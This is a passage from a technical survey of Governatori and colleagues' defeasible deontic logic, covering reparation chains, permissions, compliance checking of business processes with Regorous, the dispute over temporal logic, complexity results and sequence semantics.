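The intruder has no duty to report either, because r1 can support "report" only if leaving is obligatory, and r3 rules that out. A chain of obligations stops at an element that another rule overrides rather than skipping to the next one. This leaves the original violation without any repair, which a drafter would probably not want. The drafter can restore the duty to report by writing a separate chain for lockdowns: lockdown ⇒O ¬enter ⊗ report.

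Priorities also rank whole rules, not the individual elements of a chain. If two chains conflict at two points, the drafter cannot use a priority to make one rule prevail at the first point and the other at the second. That would require splitting one of the chains, which breaks the link between a duty and its repair.

### When the facts do not show whether a violation happened

The ban on entering is in force, but with no facts, neither "enter" nor "¬enter" is provable, so nothing shows whether anyone has broken it. Whether anyone has to leave depends on which definition one uses. Let c be an obligatory element of a chain and d the next element, and suppose that the rule's conditions hold and no other rule concerns d.

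| Version | The rule is applicable for d if | The rule is discarded for d if | If neither c nor ~c is provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | c is not a fact, or ~c is a fact | c is a fact | d is obligatory |
| 2021, as written | +∂~c | +∂c | d gets no tag |
| 2021, with strict negation | +∂~c | −∂~c | d is not obligatory |

In the 2012 version, the alternative "or ~c is a fact" makes no difference, because consistent facts that include ~c do not include c. An obligation to bring about c therefore counts as violated whenever c is not among the facts. With no facts, everyone is obliged to leave a room, whether or not they entered it, and must also report to security because no fact establishes that they left.

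The 2021 definition of "applicable" is stricter because it requires proof of the violation. But the paper's definition of "discarded" requires proof that someone has fulfilled c, when the absence of any proof of a violation should be enough, so "discarded" is not the negation of "applicable". If neither proof exists, the rule is neither applicable nor discarded, so the logic proves neither that leaving is obligatory nor that it isn't. Ordinary defeasible logic leaves literals without a tag when rules depend on each other in a circle, but the room rules contain no circle.

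The gap can also affect other duties. Suppose there is a lockdown, nobody has recorded an entry, and the drafter has not ranked r3 above r1. The logic can prove that people must not leave only if it discards r1 as an opponent. Strict negation discards r1 and gives +∂O ¬leave. The 2021 definition as written does not discard it, so the lockdown rule yields no answer. In the 2012 version, r1 is applicable for "leave" and conflicts with r3, so neither leaving nor staying is obligatory.

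Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo state that all their negative proof conditions are strong negations of the positive ones, but this definition is an exception. Their algorithm follows the strict version, because it deletes the elements after c as soon as it establishes −∂~c. Their claim that the algorithm finds exactly the provable conclusions is therefore false in this case. Replacing +∂c by −∂~c in the definition of "discarded" would fix the problem.

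Both papers also misprint which elements of the chain to check when discarding a rule. Taken literally, the 2012 definition lets an element after q discard the rule for q. The explanations below the definitions show that only elements before q matter.

Strict negation seems the best of the three, since it imposes a repair only when there is some reason to think a violation has happened. This suits a ban on entering a room, because if nothing shows that anyone has entered, probably nobody has. It does not suit every norm, however. If nothing shows that a customer has paid an invoice a month after it was due, the customer probably hasn't, and the 2012 version gives the more sensible result.

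In the 2021 version, the drafter can use constitutive rules to state what missing information means for each literal:

- ⇒ ¬enter. Nobody has entered, unless there is evidence that they have.
- invoiceOverdue ⇒ ¬paid. Once an invoice is overdue, assume that the customer has not paid.

A recorded entry or payment overrides these defaults, because defeasible rules cannot defeat facts. The badge rule r0 would need priority over the first default; otherwise a badge swipe would only produce a deadlock. With these defaults, the two readings of the 2021 version agree about both norms.

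### Strong and weak permission

Standard deontic logic treats permission as the absence of an opposite obligation. Legal theorists often distinguish this from an explicit permission, such as a licence. The 2012 version has both:

- q is weakly permitted if −∂O ~q holds, so that the opposite of q is provably not obligatory.
- q is strongly permitted if +∂P q holds, which normally requires a rule that explicitly permits q.

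Governatori and colleagues use the example of a sign that permits U-turns at a traffic light where they are normally forbidden. A prescriptive rule for U-turns doesn't capture what the sign means. If the rule has priority over the prohibition, drivers have to make a U-turn. Without that priority, the two rules block each other and U-turns are only weakly permitted.

One solution is to write the permission as a defeater, which blocks the prohibition without supporting any obligation. Governatori, Rotolo and Giovanni Sartor introduced this idea in 2005. The other solution is to add permissive rules, written ⇒P, which behave much like defeaters but can also have chains as their conclusions.

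If Pq is a fact, +∂P q follows at once. Otherwise it requires all of the following:

1. Neither O~q nor ¬Pq is a fact.
2. Some permissive rule is applicable for q.
3. Every prescriptive rule for ~q is either discarded or weaker than some applicable rule for q, which may be prescriptive or permissive.

Permissive rules do not block each other, so entering and not entering can both be permitted. A permissive rule can still block an obligation to do the opposite, and only a stronger prescriptive rule can defeat it.

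Suppose the building adds a rule for cleaners, r4: cleaner ⇒P enter. The result for a cleaner depends on its rank:

| Priority | Is entering forbidden? | Weakly permitted? | Strongly permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r4 > r1 | no | yes | yes |
| none | no | yes | no |
| r1 > r4 | yes | no | no |

A cleaner who enters violates nothing in either of the first two rows, and so has no duty to leave. The permission suspends the ban even without priority over it. Likewise, if a legislator adds a prohibition without ranking it above an existing permission, the prohibition does not take effect, although the strong permission becomes a weak one.

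The difference between the first two rows matters when another rule depends on the permission. For example, a rule that anyone with permission to enter must sign a log has "P enter" among its conditions, and only a strong permission satisfies that condition. A drafter who wants a weak permission to be enough can write "¬O ¬enter" instead. Governatori and colleagues also suggest a variant in which either kind of permission satisfies the condition.

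Strong permission implies weak permission, but not vice versa. An obligation to do something implies only weak permission to do it. This is slightly odd, since a rule that obliges the officer to enter in an emergency does not satisfy the condition "P enter" in the rule about the log.

Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued that "permitted" has only one prescriptive sense, and that the distinction between two kinds of permission describes how a permission arises within a system of norms. Others have argued that explicit permissions add nothing useful. Governatori and colleagues reply that some permissions make sense only as exceptions to an existing prohibition, while others exist only because nobody has prohibited the act.

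### Weak permissions that come from a conflict

The most disputed weak permissions arise when two obligations cancel each other out. *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori 2024) gives an example based on the rescue ship Sea Watch 3, which the Italian government banned in 2019 from rescuing migrants in waters near Italy. Maritime law requires a ship to assist a nearby vessel in distress or, if it has permission not to assist, to alert the authorities and keep clear of the area.

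If a migrant boat is in distress and neither norm has priority, assisting is neither obligatory nor forbidden, so in defeasible deontic logic both assisting and not assisting are weakly permitted. If a weak permission is enough to trigger the last rule, the ship must keep clear, and it violates this duty if it stays and helps. If the rule requires a strong permission, the ship has no such duty. In the actual case, an Italian tribunal gave maritime law priority, which removed the conflict.

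Other ways of handling exceptions do not produce these weak permissions. Governatori proves this for three standard semantics used in logic programming and formal argumentation. Under the sceptical stable semantics, for instance, the conflict has two outcomes, one in which the ship must assist and one in which it must not. Not assisting is weakly permitted only in the second, and a sceptical conclusion must hold in both, so the weak permission does not follow. In *Deontic Argumentation*, Governatori and Rotolo (2025) propose a new semantics that does support weak permission in such cases.

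This result follows from how defeasible logic defines −∂O. An applicable, unbeaten rule for assisting is enough to prove that not assisting isn't obligatory, and the opposing rule likewise proves that assisting isn't obligatory. This may not be desirable, since it seems strange that a ship should have to leave the area because two authorities gave it contradictory orders. The drafter can avoid this by requiring a strong permission, as the 2012 version does for conditions with P.

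### Chains of permissions

FCL allowed one permission at the end of a chain. The 2012 version allows several and joins them with another connective, ⊙. A chain can consist of obligations followed by permissions, or of permissions alone. The chain a ⊙ b permits b if −∂P a holds, which typically happens because another rule forbids a. The condition is not a violation of a, because a permission cannot be violated.

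In an example from Governatori and colleagues, a person has called neither an ambulance nor the fire brigade. The rules, leaving out their conditions, are:

- r1: ⇒O callAmbulance ⊗ help
- r2: ⇒O callFiremen ⊗ extinguish
- r3: ⇒P ¬help ⊙ ¬extinguish
- Priorities: r1 > r3 and r3 > r2

The person has violated the first duty in r1, so r1 supports a duty to help. The first element of r3, permission not to help, conflicts with this duty but loses because r1 > r3. The permissive chain then moves to its second element, permission not to extinguish the fire. This conflicts with the second element of r2 and wins because r3 > r2. The person must therefore help but need not put out the fire.

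When another rule defeats an element, the chain of permissions skips to the next one, whereas the chain of obligations in the lockdown example stopped. Skipping is reasonable for ranked options because someone who cannot have the first should get the second.

Another of their examples fits the definition less well. Under US copyright law, an owner may choose to recover statutory damages instead of actual damages and profits. Governatori and colleagues write this as actualDamages ⊙ statutoryDamages. But if the owner has permission to recover actual damages, the chain stops there and does not permit statutory damages. Two separate permissive rules would express the owner's choice better, since permissions do not conflict.

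### How the algorithm shortens chains

The algorithm computes the extension, which contains every literal that is provable or refutable as an obligation or permission. Like Maher's algorithm for ordinary defeasible logic, it simplifies the rules as it reaches conclusions, but it also shortens the chains:

1. For each fact, delete the fact from the conditions of rules, and delete any rule that has its opposite as a condition. If the fact fulfils an obligation in a chain, cut off everything after that element.
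2. If no prescriptive rule for q is left, conclude −∂O q. Do the same for permissions.
3. Find a prescriptive rule with no conditions left, and let q be the first element of its chain. If no rule for ~q is stronger than this one, conclude −∂O ~q. If rules for q beat every rule for ~q, conclude +∂O q.
4. After +∂O q, delete q from the chains of obligations that contain it, so that the next element moves up. Also cut any such chain at ~q, and delete ~q along with everything after it.
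5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a complete pass produces nothing new.

Permissive rules go through similar steps, except that the program deletes a refuted permission from its chain and keeps the rest.

Step 4 moves to the next element without checking for a violation. In the 2012 version this is correct, because step 1 has already shortened every chain in which someone has fulfilled a duty, and every other duty counts as violated. The 2021 algorithm also cuts off the elements after q when it finds −∂~q. In the room example, it changes the chain in r1 as follows:

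| Facts | Successive forms of the chain | Duties derived from r1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | ¬enter; then empty | ¬enter |
| enter | ¬enter ⊗ leave; leave; then empty | ¬enter, leave |
| enter, ¬leave | ¬enter ⊗ leave ⊗ report; leave ⊗ report; report; then empty | ¬enter, leave, report |
| enter, emergency | empty as soon as r2 makes entering obligatory | none |

Any element that the program cuts off without using has no rule left to support it, and gets −∂O at the next pass.

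The 2012 pseudocode leaves out two of the deletions it needs. It removes a rule if the facts contain the opposite of one of the rule's plain conditions, but not if they contain neither the condition nor its opposite. Rule r2 would therefore stay in the theory when there is no emergency, and prevent the program from concluding that entering is forbidden. Adding ¬emergency to the facts solves this. More generally, both this problem and the one about unproved violations disappear if, for each plain literal, the facts contain either the literal or its opposite.

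The other omission concerns unresolved conflicts. If there is an emergency but no priority between r1 and r2, the program refutes both "enter" and "¬enter" as obligations. One of the paper's lemmas requires it to then cut the chain in r1, but the procedure for refuted literals changes only the conditions of rules. The literals "leave" and "report" remain after "¬enter" in the chain and never get a tag. Both omissions are easy to correct without slowing the program much.

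### Why the algorithm takes linear time

Governatori and colleagues prove that the algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the theory, S, which they define as the number of occurrences of literals plus the number of rules. A rough count would give a higher bound of S², because the algorithm may have to change every rule for each literal, and both the number of literals and the number of rules can grow with S.

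As in Maher's algorithm, the actual bound is lower because the program only deletes, so the total number of deletions across all literals cannot exceed S. It stores data in hash tables, which let it look up an item directly, instead of Maher's linked lists.

The algorithm also handles priorities directly, so it doesn't need Maher's compiling step. It keeps a list of the rules that a stronger rule has defeated, an idea from a 2011 paper by Ho-Pun Lam and Governatori.

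The proof is a little too quick in two places. In one, S does not include the number of priorities, although the program has to store and read them. With 1,000 rules for q and 1,000 for ~q, there could be a million priorities. Counting each priority as part of the size, as Maher did, corrects this.

The main loop also rechecks every undecided literal on each pass. If 1,000 duties each depend on the one before, and the program happens to examine them in reverse order, each pass settles only one duty and the program makes about 500,000 checks. The 2012 algorithm would avoid this and be linear too if it kept a list of new conclusions to follow up, as Maher's does.

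Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo restate the bound as the number of atoms (literals without negation signs) multiplied by the number of rules, which is looser. A theory with 1,000 atoms and 1,000 rules of three literals each has a size of 4,000, while the product is a million. The bound in terms of size also shows that reparation chains take little computation, because adding an element to a chain adds one occurrence of a literal, the same as adding a condition to a rule.

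## Deadlines and the checking of whole processes, 2007 to 2018

The logics described so far derive obligations from a single set of facts, and FCL relies on another program to track deadlines. A company that wants to check a procedure against a regulation needs more than this, because a procedure is a sequence of steps during which obligations begin, fall due and end. In 2007 Shazia Sadiq, Governatori and Kioumars Naimiri proposed comparing a formal model of the procedure with a formal version of the rules, so that the company could find violations before anyone carried the procedure out. To do this, a program needs exact criteria for when someone has violated an obligation.

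### Kinds of obligation in time

In *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, Governatori (2014) classifies obligations by how long they last and what fulfils them. Suppose a duty to bring about q is in force from step n to step m of a trace, one possible sequence of steps.

| Kind | Someone violates it if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual (n = m) | q does not hold at that step | Acknowledge a complaint made by phone immediately |
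| Achievement, non-pre-emptive | q holds at no step from n to m | Acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days |
| Achievement, pre-emptive | q holds at no step up to m, including steps before n | Report a movement of cash before it takes place |
| Maintenance | q fails to hold at some step from n to m | Do not chase a disputed debt while the complaint about it is unresolved |

The cash example comes from an Australian law against money laundering, and the others come from Australia's 2012 consumer code for telecommunications. The cash example doesn't quite fit the definition, because the law requires the report before the money moves, whereas a pre-emptive obligation only allows someone to act early.

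Achievement and maintenance obligations are persistent, meaning that they stay in force until something ends them. A persistent obligation may or may not survive its own violation, and Governatori calls one that does "perdurant". For example, a company that misses the two-day deadline must still acknowledge the complaint, and may owe a penalty as well. However, the formal definition of "perdurant" leaves out the deadline. Taken literally, it implies that anyone who waits until the third step of a five-step obligation has already violated it.

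Compensation works much as in a reparation chain, except that a violation can bring several obligations into force at once. The violation is compensated if each of these obligations is either not violated or itself compensated. When they can be fulfilled depends on their kind. For example, paying a fine before the violation does not count if the obligation to pay it is non-pre-emptive.

As written, this definition also counts a violation as compensated when the obligation has no compensatory obligations, because there are none to violate. The definition should require at least one compensatory obligation.

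### A payment deadline

Suppose a customer must pay an invoice within seven days or pay a $50 late fee. Written as a plain chain, this rule is invoice ⇒O pay ⊗ fee. An invoice for $1,000 arrives on day 0. If a program misclassifies the obligation to pay, its verdict can be wrong in several ways.

| What the customer does | Correct verdict | Mistaken reading | Resulting verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
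| Pays $1,000 on day 5 | No violation | Maintenance | Violation on day 0, so the fee is due |
| Pays $1,000 two days before the invoice arrives | No violation | Non-pre-emptive | Violation after day 7, so the fee is due |
| Pays only the $50, on day 9 | Still owes $1,000 | Non-perdurant | Violation repaired, nothing more to pay |

The mistake in the top row occurs if a program runs the 2012 version of defeasible deontic logic every day, because that version treats a duty as violated whenever the facts don't include its fulfilment. The mistake in the bottom row did not occur in the contract between ABC Company and ISP Plus, because the repair was to "pay with interest", which includes the original price.

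Later versions of FCL label each element of a chain with its kind. Here, "pay" would be a pre-emptive, perdurant achievement obligation, and "fee" a non-pre-emptive, non-perdurant one. The labels are easy to get wrong. In one of Governatori's own examples, a restaurant must display its licence or pay a fine. According to the explanation, the restaurant cannot pay the fine in advance, but the rule labels the fine as pre-emptive. Under that label, a restaurant could pay first and then take the licence down, and the violation would already be repaired.

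Even the right labels don't fully solve the problem in the bottom row. Governatori explains that someone who violates a perdurant obligation must satisfy both the original duty and the penalty. But the definition of compensation requires only the penalty, so a customer who pays the $50 penalty but never the $1,000 has still compensated for the violation. The drafter can prevent this by adding a separate duty to pay the $1,000 eventually, with no repair attached.

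Governatori and Rotolo (2011), in *Justice Delayed Is Justice Denied*, added time to the logic of violations itself, so that its chains could include different kinds of obligation and different time limits. The journal version, *Time and Compensation Mechanisms in Checking Legal Compliance*, appeared in 2019. In *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*, Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn examined an alternative, the event calculus, which is a logic of how events start and end states of affairs. They found that it needed an extension to represent the various kinds of obligation.

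### Checking a trace step by step

A business process model consists of tasks and the connectors between them. At an exclusive split, the process takes exactly one of the branches. At a parallel split, it takes all of them, and their tasks can occur in any order. For example, if task A leads to a choice between C and B, and B leads to D and E in parallel, the process has three traces: A–C, A–B–D–E and A–B–E–D.

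Someone first has to annotate each task with its effects, which are literals such as "the customer has received an acknowledgement". A program then goes through a trace one task at a time:

1. It adds the task's effects to the current state. A new literal replaces its opposite, and everything else carries over.
2. It uses a defeasible reasoner to find which obligations come into force in that state.
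3. It adds these to the obligations carried over from the previous task.
4. It marks each obligation as fulfilled, violated or pending, and checks whether any violation has been compensated.

Take two rules based on the telecommunications code, with an invented $20 credit as a repair:

- c1: Whoever receives an emailed complaint must acknowledge it within two working days, failing which they must credit the customer $20. The duty to acknowledge is perdurant, and neither duty is pre-emptive.
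- c2: While a complaint is unresolved, the company must not chase the debt. This is a maintenance obligation with no repair.

| Task | Effects | Acknowledge | Credit $20 | Don't chase the debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive email | complaint, ¬resolved, ¬chase | pending | not in force | in force |
| 2. Investigate for three days | deadlinePassed | violated, still in force | pending | in force |
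| 3. Acknowledge | acknowledged | done late | pending | in force |
| 4. Credit the customer | credited | violation compensated | fulfilled | in force |
| 5. Resolve the complaint | resolved | – | – | ends without violation |

The trace is weakly compliant, meaning that it contains a violation but every violation has been compensated. The logic of violations calls this a sub-ideal situation. If the company had acknowledged the complaint before investigating, it would have owed no credit and the trace would be fully compliant. If it had acknowledged the complaint late and not paid the credit, the trace would be non-compliant.

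The literal ¬chase has to appear among the effects of task 1 because the definition treats a maintenance obligation as violated at any step where its literal is missing. If nobody records that the company is not chasing the debt, the program reports a violation.

Now suppose that the accounts department sends a payment reminder in parallel with these tasks. The reminder can come at any of six points. It does no harm before task 1 or after task 5, but at the other four points it violates c2. The process therefore has both compliant and non-compliant traces. Governatori calls a process fully compliant if every trace complies and partially compliant if at least one does. (At one point the 2014 paper also uses "weakly compliant" for the latter, which has nothing to do with compensation.)

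### The Regorous trial

The program Regorous carries out this procedure on process models in BPMN, a standard graphical notation. If a process is not compliant, Regorous lists the traces, tasks, rules and obligations responsible.

Its main reported trial took place in May and June 2012, on the complaint-handling section of the telecommunications code. The code was to take effect that September, and operators would have to attest each year that they complied. The section has about 100 sub-clauses, and the code defines about 120 terms. The research team translated the section by hand into 176 rules, of which 33 only define terms. The translation contains 223 atomic propositions and seven priorities between rules.

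| Deontic effect | Distinct occurrences |
|---|---|
| Achievement obligations, pre-emptive | 41 |
| Achievement obligations, non-pre-emptive | 49 |
| Maintenance obligations | 11 |
| Prohibitions | 7 |
| Punctual obligations | 5 |
| Permissions | 9 |
| Compensations | 2 |

Judging by these numbers, kinds of obligation seem to matter a great deal in real regulations. Only 5 of the 90 achievement obligations end when someone violates them. But the section contains only two compensations, so the trial barely tested reparation chains.

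The operator that took part had no formal process models, so its experts, who knew the code but had never modelled processes, worked with the researchers to draw them. Regorous found several places where the existing processes did not comply with the new code. The operator already knew about some of these. Others were new to its analysts, who agreed that they were real problems. The team then corrected the processes and added a few that the new code required.

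This produced six models. Regorous could check five of them in seconds. The largest had 41 tasks and 12 decision points, and its longest path had 33 tasks including two loops. Checking it took about 40 seconds on a laptop.

The trial shows that the program can find violations that experienced staff have missed. The program's reliability is harder to judge because Governatori does not report how many problems it found or overlooked. It could easily overlook a violation if a rule or annotation were missing.

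Loops can also cause the program to miss violations. In *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology*, Governatori explains that the program examines every trace but unfolds each loop only once. If a rule forbids sending a customer more than five reminders, a trace that goes through the reminder loop once will not violate it.

Governatori also reports successful pilots in banking, insurance and construction. The same procedure can replay a company's log for an audit, or show which obligations are in force while a process is running.

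### The dispute over temporal logic

Several rival compliance checkers used linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes runs of a system as sequences of states. Gp means that p holds now and at every later state, and Fp means that p holds now or at some later state. Engineers already had good tools for checking hardware and software against LTL formulas, so it was natural to try writing norms in LTL too.

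Governatori doubts that this works. The obvious approach, using G for maintenance obligations and F for achievement obligations, would make F represent permissions as well. P is short for ¬O¬, so if G replaces O, Pp becomes ¬G¬p, which is equivalent to Fp.

*Thou Shalt is not You Will* develops this objection with a fictional privacy act:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
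2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

An organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information on the same day. The next day it destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of the personal information, but the organisation never had permission to collect it. Collecting the medical information was therefore illegal, and nothing excuses it. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all of them agreed.

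To encode the act, Governatori defines a temporal version of ⊗. The formula p ⊗ q is true of a run if p always holds, or if p fails at some state and q holds at that state or a later one. The encoding has four formulas, and all of them are true of the organisation's run:

| Formula | Intended meaning | Why it is true of the run |
|---|---|---|
| N1: ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy) | Sections 1 and 2 | Destruction follows collection |
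| N2: order → F personal | A court order permits collection | There is no court order |
| N3: G¬personal → G¬medical | If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | The organisation does collect personal information |
| N4: F personal → F medical | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information | The organisation collects both |

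The encoding therefore classifies an illegal run as compliant. Formula N3 should have detected the violation, but its ban on collecting medical information ends once somebody collects personal information, even illegally.

The encoding also makes the opposite mistake. An agency may legally obtain a court order and then collect nothing, but N2 is false in that case. It may also legally collect only personal information under the order, but then N4 is false.

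Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that these faults belong to the formulas and not to LTL. "You may collect" does not mean "you will collect", so F is the wrong way to express a permission. They classify the runs directly, with formulas that simplify slightly to:

- Fully compliant: G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)).
- Weakly compliant: F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical).
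- Violating: F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy))).

Every possible run satisfies exactly one of these. The organisation's run counts as violating because it includes collecting medical information without a court order.

Governatori had already conceded that the example refutes only one encoding, and that someone could write correct formulas after working out which runs are legal. The objection is that people would then have to do all the legal reasoning before using the logic. This applies to some extent to Alechina and colleagues' formulas. Permission does not appear in the formulas because Alechina and colleagues worked out for themselves that having permission to collect personal information amounts to having a court order.

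The difference matters when the law changes. Suppose that an amendment also permits collecting personal information with the person's consent. "Order" would have to become "order ∨ consent" in five places in the formulas above. In defeasible deontic logic, the original act could be written as:

- p1: ⇒O ¬personal ⊗ destroy
- p2: order ⇒P personal
- p3: ⇒O ¬medical
- p4: P personal ⇒P medical
- Priorities: p2 > p1 and p4 > p3

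The amendment would add only the rule "consent ⇒P personal" and its priority over p1. These rules also give the correct result for the organisation. Without a court order, p2 does not apply, so collecting personal information is a violation, which the destruction repairs. Since there is no permission to collect personal information, p4 does not apply either, and collecting the medical information violates p3.

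Someone using LTL could get much of this benefit by defining a literal "mayCollect" once and using it in every formula. Older work similarly labelled states as violations. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes how such a label let dynamic logic, a logic of actions, handle some contrary-to-duty paradoxes. A later version in the temporal logic CTL* added deadlines but could not represent recurring obligations, such as paying rent.

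Alechina and colleagues are right that LTL can express the norms in this example. Governatori's better point is that LTL does not help to derive the legal runs from rules with exceptions. The two approaches could be combined: a defeasible reasoner would work out what is permitted at each step, and LTL would describe which runs comply. *No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi 2015) makes a similar case against using LTL for business processes.

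Governatori also conjectures that the paradox affects any logic in which something is permitted if it happens in at least one legal state. A state with a compensated violation is still legal, though not ideal, so the violation itself would count as permitted.

### Why checking every trace is hard

A program can check one trace quickly. It goes through the states in order, keeping a list of the active obligations, and tests each one at each state. A trace of 20 tasks with 100 obligations needs about 2,000 tests.

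Even a small process can have many traces. A process with ten two-way choices in a row has 1,024, and one with ten parallel tasks has 3,628,800. These counts don't prove that checking compliance is hard, because a method might not need to examine every trace. In *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen proved that no method is likely to be fast on every process.

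They studied a simplified problem, without loops, compensations or perdurant obligations, in which the branches of a process must be properly nested inside one another. Many real processes have this structure, including 406 of the 604 in a collection of reference models from the software company SAP. The results are:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does this trace comply? | Polynomial time |
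| Does at least one trace comply? | NP-complete |
| Does every trace comply? | coNP-complete |
| Does no trace comply? | coNP-complete |

For an NP-complete problem, a program can quickly check a proposed example, here a compliant trace, but no known method always finds one quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, the same is true of counterexamples.

The NP-completeness proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a route along one-way roads can visit every town in a given set exactly once. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues turn each town into a task and put all the tasks in parallel, so that each trace visits the towns in a different order. Wherever there is no road from one town to another, a punctual obligation forbids visiting the second immediately after the first. A trace complies if and only if it follows a possible route, so any fast test for partial compliance would also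 solve the route problem.

The proof for full compliance uses the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for all values of its variables. For each variable, the process chooses between a task that makes it true and a task that makes it false. A final task triggers an obligation that the formula be true. Every trace therefore complies if and only if the formula is true for all values of its variables.

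The hardness therefore comes from parallel tasks and exclusive choices, together with complex formulas in the second proof, not from exceptions or reparation chains. Adding chains cannot make the general problem easier, since the simplified problem is a special case of it. Chains should not put the problem in a harder class either, as long as a program can still check each trace in polynomial time. Switching to temporal logic doesn't avoid the difficulty. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues point out that checking a system against LTL formulas is PSPACE-complete in general, which most computer scientists believe is harder still.

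Full compliance is much easier to check when the obligations are restricted to literals. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2020) gives a polynomial-time method for this case, which works upwards through the nested blocks of the process and looks for ways in which an obligation could fail. Full compliance suits this approach because a program can check each obligation separately to see whether any trace violates it. Partial compliance requires a single trace that satisfies all the obligations together, and it remains hard even with literals because they are enough to express the route problem.

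Governatori says experience with the pilots suggests these limits rarely matter in practice. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues, in *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models*, agree that brute force usually works on real models, but not where computing power is scarce, as on a blockchain. Parallel tasks are probably a greater problem than decision points. The 12 decision points in the largest telecommunications model allow at most 6,144 combinations of choices if the process reaches each of them once. If Regorous checked that many traces in its 40 seconds, checking every order of ten parallel tasks at that rate would take between six and seven hours.

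Some programs save time by accepting approximate answers. A method by Jörg Hoffmann, Ingo Weber and Governatori runs in polynomial time by working out the effects of each branch separately. Where exclusive branches rejoin, it keeps only the literals they share. But it does not check the possible orders of parallel tasks, and in the complaints example the order alone determines whether the payment reminder is illegal.

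## What a reparation chain means, 2014 to 2021

By 2013, programs could compute which obligations follow from a reparation chain, but nobody had settled what the violation operator, ⊗, means. The chain *return ⊗ fine* resembles two ordinary statements, that borrowers ought to return the book on time and that borrowers who don't ought to pay a fine. If the two statements together are equivalent to the chain, ⊗ is only an abbreviation.

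### Sequence semantics

Standard possible-worlds semantics is poorly suited to defining reparation chains because it makes a compensated violation count as permitted. Erica Calardo, Governatori and Rotolo proposed a different semantics in 2014, which Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues revised in *Sequence Semantics for Norms and Obligations* (2016). The revised version represents norms separately from the obligations they generate.

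It builds on neighbourhood semantics, in which every statement corresponds to the set of worlds where it is true. Each world w has a list, N(w), of the sets that are obligatory there, and Oa is true at w if the set for a is on the list. The list can contain two sets but not their overlap, so Oa and Ob do not imply O(a ∧ b).

Sequence semantics gives each world a second list, C(w), which contains finite sequences of sets. The chain a ⊗ b is true at w if C(w) contains ⟨A, B⟩, where A and B are the sets for a and b. The most basic system has only the first of these conditions, and the stronger ones add some or all of the rest:

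- Adding or deleting a later duplicate of a set gives another sequence in C(w).
- Deleting the last set of a sequence also gives a sequence in C(w), if anything is left.
- The first set of every sequence is in N(w).
- If w lies outside the first k sets of a sequence, the next set is in N(w).
- If w lies outside the first set, the rest of the sequence is in C(w).

Take three worlds. The borrower returns the book on time in world 1, is late and pays the fine in world 2, and is late and doesn't pay in world 3. The set for "return", R, is {1}, and the set for "fine", F, is {2}. If return ⊗ fine is true at every world, the conditions require the following, leaving out sequences with duplicates:

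| World | Sequences in C(w) | Sets in N(w) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. On time | ⟨R, F⟩, ⟨R⟩ | R |
| 2. Late, fine paid | ⟨R, F⟩, ⟨R⟩, ⟨F⟩ | R, F |
| 3. Late, fine unpaid | ⟨R, F⟩, ⟨R⟩, ⟨F⟩ | R, F |

Returning on time is obligatory even in world 2, so paying the fine does not make lateness permitted.

The last condition needs an exception. Duplicates are harmless, so ⟨R, F, R⟩ is in C(2), and dropping its first set leaves ⟨F, R⟩. That would mean returning the book on time makes up for not paying the fine. Governatori and colleagues' axiom prevents this by applying only if the rest of the chain doesn't repeat the first element, but their condition on models omits this restriction.

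Another of their conditions is too strong. For systems that define permission as the absence of a contrary obligation, it requires a set to be in N(w) if and only if its complement is not. Everything would then be either obligatory or forbidden. The axioms imply only that a set and its complement are not both in N(w).

Governatori and colleagues also consider a version in which a later element of a chain becomes obligatory only if the earlier elements were obligatory as well as unfulfilled. Suppose the norms are a ⊗ b and ¬a ⊗ c, the first has priority, and someone does a. If the priority means that ¬a was never obligatory, this person has violated nothing and isn't obliged to do c. Defeasible deontic logic works this way, which is why an officer who enters the restricted room in an emergency doesn't have to leave. But in the modal systems with detachment axioms that Governatori and colleagues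 prove complete, this version is equivalent to the one that requires only that the earlier elements were unfulfilled. Those systems make the first element of every true chain obligatory, so anyone who fails to fulfil it violates it, and the same reasoning applies to each later element.

The semantics defines precisely what follows from a chain, but it doesn't explain why one act compensates for failing to do another, for example why paying makes up for being late. A chain is true because the matching sequence is on a list in the model. Governatori and colleagues contrast a ⊗ b with two separate norms that require a and b unconditionally, so b is due even from people who do a. The more serious alternative makes b conditional on ¬a.

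### Lang's reduction

Timo Lang's *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (2020) compares chains with that rival. It translates them into ordinary conditional obligations:

- a ⊗ b becomes Oa ∧ (¬a → Ob).
- a ⊗ b ⊗ c becomes Oa ∧ (¬a → Ob) ∧ (¬a ∧ ¬b → Oc).

Longer chains follow the same pattern, and a chain with the single element a, written ⊗a, becomes Oa.

The translation is into a logic called E, which adds to propositional logic the rule that if a and b are logically equivalent, so are Oa and Ob. Its models are neighbourhood models without sequences. The logic with chains adds the principles behind the conditions above, and both logics can include further axioms about O, such as D.

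Lang proved that if chains occur in an argument only as assumptions, the conclusion follows in the logic with chains if and only if it follows in the base logic after translation. Formally, each chain must be on the left of an odd number of implications, where ¬a counts as "a implies a contradiction".

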